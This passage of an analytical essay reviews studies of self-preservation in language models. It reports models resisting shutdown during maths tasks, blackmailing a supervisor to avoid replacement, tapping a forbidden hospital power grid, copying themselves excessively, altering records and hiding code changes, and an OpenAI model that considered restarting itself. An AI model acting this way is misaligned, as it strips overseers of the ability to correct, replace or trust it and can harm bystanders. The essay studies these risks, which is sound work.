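| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
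| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model in each condition. If so, the models went for the treasure in 45 of 48 trials when the route was safe and in 31 of 48 when it was deadly. Five of the eight models obeyed less often when the route was deadly.

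The game condition added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. GPT-4o then attacked in one trial instead of five. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression in the original version may therefore reflect a genuine survival instinct. That conclusion seems strange, because nothing was at stake in either version and people usually kill more freely in games than in life. It seems more likely that GPT-4o was responding to the kind of story it appeared to be in. Even that is uncertain, because with so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 8 per cent of the time.

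The poison experiment is a poor test of instrumental convergence because the only route to the treasure goes through the poison. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, an agent that protects itself here fails at its task. So the agents that turned back weren't staying alive to complete the task. They may have valued survival above it, or guessed that whoever set it wouldn't want them to die.

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results support this for only one of the four pairs of larger and smaller models, GPT-4o and its mini version. GPT-4.1 never attacked, and the two Gemini models attacked equally often under the original prompt. The pattern was reversed in the poison experiment, where the smaller model gave up more often in three pairs and equally often in the fourth.

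### Weak and strong models

Larger studies also give a mixed answer. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes early questionnaires in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. Models with more training from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers serve as the reward, also expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But questionnaire answers don't show whether the models would act on these preferences.

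Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Survive at All Costs*, wrote 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a threat such as a better competitor. It can behave ethically and risk being shut down, or save itself by doing harm. The researchers asked 20 models for two thoughts about each scenario, one to show to users and an "inner thought" that nobody else would see, with a choice in each. These are the shares of harmful choices in the inner thoughts:

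| Family | Smaller to larger models |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 46% (8 billion parameters), 65% (70 billion), 42% (405 billion) |
| Qwen3 without reasoning | 41% (30 billion), 89% (235 billion) |
| Qwen3 with reasoning | 26% (8 billion), 1% (30 billion), 53% (235 billion) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 40% (Flash), 56% (Pro) |
| gpt-oss | 2% (20 billion), 0.1% (120 billion) |
| Claude | 0% (Sonnet 4), 3% (Opus 4.1) |

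Lu and colleagues say that stronger models in a family tend to make more harmful choices. Several of these comparisons fit that pattern, but the largest Llama model made fewer harmful choices than the smallest, and the middle Qwen model made almost none. The gpt-oss figures are low mostly because the models refused to answer. The company that trained a model seems to matter at least as much as the model's size.

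Asking a model for a secret thought also invites it to write a story about a deceptive machine. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 1 per cent of the thoughts it wrote for users and in 93 per cent of its inner thoughts. When the researchers asked for just one thought, the smallest Llama model's rate of harmful choices fell from 46 to 4 per cent.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, used a more careful design. A model receives test scores for two AI systems, and the newer system scores slightly better on average. The model recommends whether to switch, once while playing the system already in use and once while playing the proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it recommends keeping the old system when playing that system, but switching when playing the new one.

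Thirteen of the 23 models had a self-preservation rate above 40 per cent. The researchers also listed each model's score on a test of graduate-level science, which had almost no relation to its self-preservation rate. The correlation is about −0.2, well within what chance would produce with 23 models. Mistral-Nemo scored 35 per cent in science and had a self-preservation rate of 77 per cent, while a version of Grok 4 scored 86 per cent and had a rate of 78 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83 per cent and had a rate of 3.5 per cent.

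A high rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model cares about itself, since it could simply be arguing for whichever side it is given. To test this, Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. Models playing the replacement mostly made the same recommendations as they did as outsiders, but those with the highest rates often made different ones when playing the old system. This makes it less likely that they were arguing equally for either side. They could still have been acting out how a threatened incumbent behaves.

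In other studies, researchers gave agents the goal of surviving, so the results can show what agents will do to survive but not that a survival drive arises unprompted. In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) put four copies of a model in a game where each had to keep its power supply going for 13 turns. The agents could share a battery or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Of the 11 models tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B hardly ever tapped the grid. The newer Gemini 2.0 Flash and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 tapped it often, and some models did so even when they had enough power to survive without it. In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) gave GPT-4o and two much simpler learning programs a built-in drive to survive and had them play a text adventure. All three behaved less ethically as the danger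 grew.

Weak language models show these behaviours, and on most of these tests a model's size poorly predicts how often it shows them. This supports the claim that self-preserving behaviour doesn't require the highest intelligence available. It is weaker evidence about very simple agents, since even an 8-billion-parameter model can read a scenario and compare two options in it, which no insect can do.

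### Copying themselves

Model size matters more for self-copying. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that larger models had a higher risk of copying themselves than smaller models in the same family. Running a copy on a real computer system takes many steps, and a weak model can fail at any of them. *SOCK* (2025) describes earlier tests in which more capable models completed more of the steps.

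Model families again differ widely. In the first of these studies, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 made excessive copies of itself in 100 per cent of trials, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 did so in 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which is at least as capable, did the assigned task perfectly and never made excessive copies.

Being able to copy oneself is also different from tending to do it. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) covers thirty models from eight families, chosen partly to show how the ability changes with size and version. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) objects that a high success rate isn't the same as a high risk, and instead gives more than 20 agents ordinary jobs that might give them a reason to copy themselves. Unlike the Slammer worm, a language model has to work out how to copy itself, so the link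 between capability and self-replication here mostly reflects skill at copying.

### Shutdown tests

In the best-known shutdown experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would shut them down. According to the summary of results in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. This seems at first to favour the standard thesis.

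The researchers then asked the models to allow the shutdown, which reduced resistance to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they made clear that the request applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials. When they put the request above every other instruction, the figure fell to 2 per cent.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also explained to three leading models how to comply. The models then stopped resisting entirely, even when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time when the request came after they had finished the maths. If the models had a strong wish to survive, they should have resisted in both cases.

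Palisade found that models resisted more often when told they would never run again, according to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*. This could reflect a weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions easily override, or it could equally be another effect of dramatic wording.

Weaker models may have complied partly because they didn't notice that shutdown would stop them from finishing, or couldn't prevent it. In that case the experiment measured how well models pursue a task through obstacles, including shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model, so the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

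### Obedience to an unclear task

Ambiguous instructions explain the maths results well. The models were told both to solve the problems and to shut down, without a clear statement of which took priority.

Instrumental reasoning still matters, though. A model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its maths is doing what Russell's robot does with the coffee, and clarifying one instruction removes only one of many conflicts. The reply is that a goal from the prompt is much easier to manage than one a model carries from job to job, since if one sentence can put shutdown above the task, people can add it. This seems right about the systems in the experiment, provided someone thinks of the sentence beforehand.

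Ambiguity explains other results less well. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. When the company tested sixteen leading models in similar scenarios, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta used blackmail 80 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Most of the models still used blackmail in a version where they had no assigned goal and their replacement would have the same aims.

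### Imitation of human text

Language models learn from text that includes people's own wish to live and fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off. Drexler accepts that models can imitate what they read. They could imitate self-preservation the same way they reproduce spelling, without the behaviour serving any goal.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the models read about AI. They then asked the models thousands of questions in which an AI could either behave well or do something, such as avoid shutdown or gain resources, that would help it with many possible goals.

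| What the model read | Bad choices on topics the added documents covered | Bad choices on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Since the models were otherwise alike, the text they were trained on must have caused the differences. The good examples still helped after the researchers further trained the models to be safe and helpful. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

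The evidence that stories about bad AI cause bad behaviour is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50 per cent, so the scores of 45 and 51 could partly reflect confusion. Adding more such stories had no effect on topics they didn't cover. Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices on both sets of questions, but many remained. Those may have come from what people write about themselves, or from guessing.

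Other findings are also consistent with imitation. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that expanded prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while more restrictive prompts reduced it in most. Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. A model that cared only about itself would have little reason to do that, but human writing often describes people protecting friends and strangers. The researchers also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents as an explanation.

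If language models show self-preservation mainly because they imitate the books and websites people wrote, the drive originally came from human evolution. The models would then be poor evidence that machines with arbitrary goals develop self-preservation independently.

### Habits from later training

Training after the reading stage can also create such behaviour, as it did in the small agents that learned to disable an off switch. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that learned from short examples to argue against their own replacement by citing unfinished work and lost context. In one of 36 longer test conversations, a user repeatedly asked for a short note about a fault in a computer system, and the model kept recommending that people leave it running. The habit had spread beyond the examples, though the model neither refused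 the request nor lied.

This shows that deliberate training can produce a self-preserving habit, but not whether ordinary commercial training does so by accident. Anthropic's researchers considered whether their blackmail results arose because they had unintentionally rewarded the behaviour, because it had spread from an unrelated part of training, or because safety training had left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned from text. They now think the gaps are largely responsible, which again suggests imitation.

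### Reasoning about survival

Migliarini and colleagues found that models protected themselves less often when they reasoned more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a self-preservation rate of 70 per cent with little reasoning, 55 per cent with a medium amount and 38 per cent with a lot. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 86 per cent to 42 per cent when the researchers let it reason. If the models protected themselves because they had worked out that survival was useful, more reasoning should have raised these rates.

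The models may have used some of that reasoning to infer that they were being tested. When the researchers added the words "This is an evaluation", the rate fell from 33 to 20 per cent for a Qwen model that reasons but hardly changed for a similar model that doesn't. So it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

Models respond to the instrumental argument for self-preservation when they are given it. Lu and colleagues reminded three small models that they could no longer help anyone after a shutdown, which is Omohundro's point about the chess robot. Harmful choices rose from 8 to 46 per cent in Qwen3-8B, from 4 to 10 per cent in a Llama model and from 6 to 14 per cent in the third model. Reminders about the model's value to society or about long-term interests had less effect. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the shutdown reminder also called a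 switched-off model a useless entity, which is more an insult than part of the argument.

Migliarini and colleagues found that describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the self-preservation rate from 77 to 68 per cent in one Qwen model and from 33 to 17 per cent in the one that reasons. Calling the replacement a competitor raised the rate slightly. These results are compatible with instrumental reasoning, since a machine has less reason to resist a successor that shares its goals. But a human professional might react in the same way, so the models could also be imitating people.

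### Cleverness or confusion

Some people think this behaviour reflects stupidity more than cunning. On this view, a model that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems is like a literal-minded employee who keeps stacking shelves while the building burns. Neither understands what the person who gave the order would want.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how incoherent a model's failures are. The researchers give a model the same task many times and divide its error into bias, which stays the same across runs, and variance, which changes from run to run. Incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, so a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score low. The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size depended on the experiment.

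The size comparisons give this view only partial support. If poor understanding were the main cause, weaker models should protect themselves more. They did turn back from the poison more often, but that was arguably sensible. The self-preservation rates that Migliarini and colleagues reported fall only slightly as science scores rise, and the model with the highest science score, GPT-5.2-Chat, had a rate of 61 per cent. The most capable models resisted shutdown most during the maths problems.

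The models' errors in these tests were consistently in their own favour, which suggests that they were not choosing at random. A model that recommended one system or the other at random would have a self-preservation rate of 25 per cent, but it would make the reverse mistake just as often, arguing for replacement when it played the old system and against it when it played the new one. Migliarini and colleagues found that the models hardly ever made the reverse mistake.

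Confusion is a better explanation for the maths experiment, where clearer instructions fixed the problem. But a model has to be fairly capable to be confused in that way, because it has to see that shutdown would interrupt the task before it can wrongly conclude that the task matters more.

### From tests to real work

Most of this evidence comes from short, artificial scenarios. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered all of it and would apply outside the laboratory. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious flaws, not that the risk is small. They rated the evidence on self-copying only "speculative" because the two studies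 they found disagreed. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use.

A model that passes one test may still fail another. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios since 2025, but in further workplace simulations, some agents altered records or hid changes to code.

*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an incident that happened during real work at OpenAI. An internal model assisting a researcher read in a chat channel that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but dropped the idea. Instead, it wrote handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key, which it used to move its work to the new system.

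This looks more like a reasoned subgoal than anything in the Sugarscape experiments does, because the model noticed a threat that nobody had set up as a test and prepared for it. But it mostly protected the job, since handover notes help whichever copy does the work next. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that the behaviour didn't amount to misalignment, but that a model which plans for its own shutdown could make other failures more serious.
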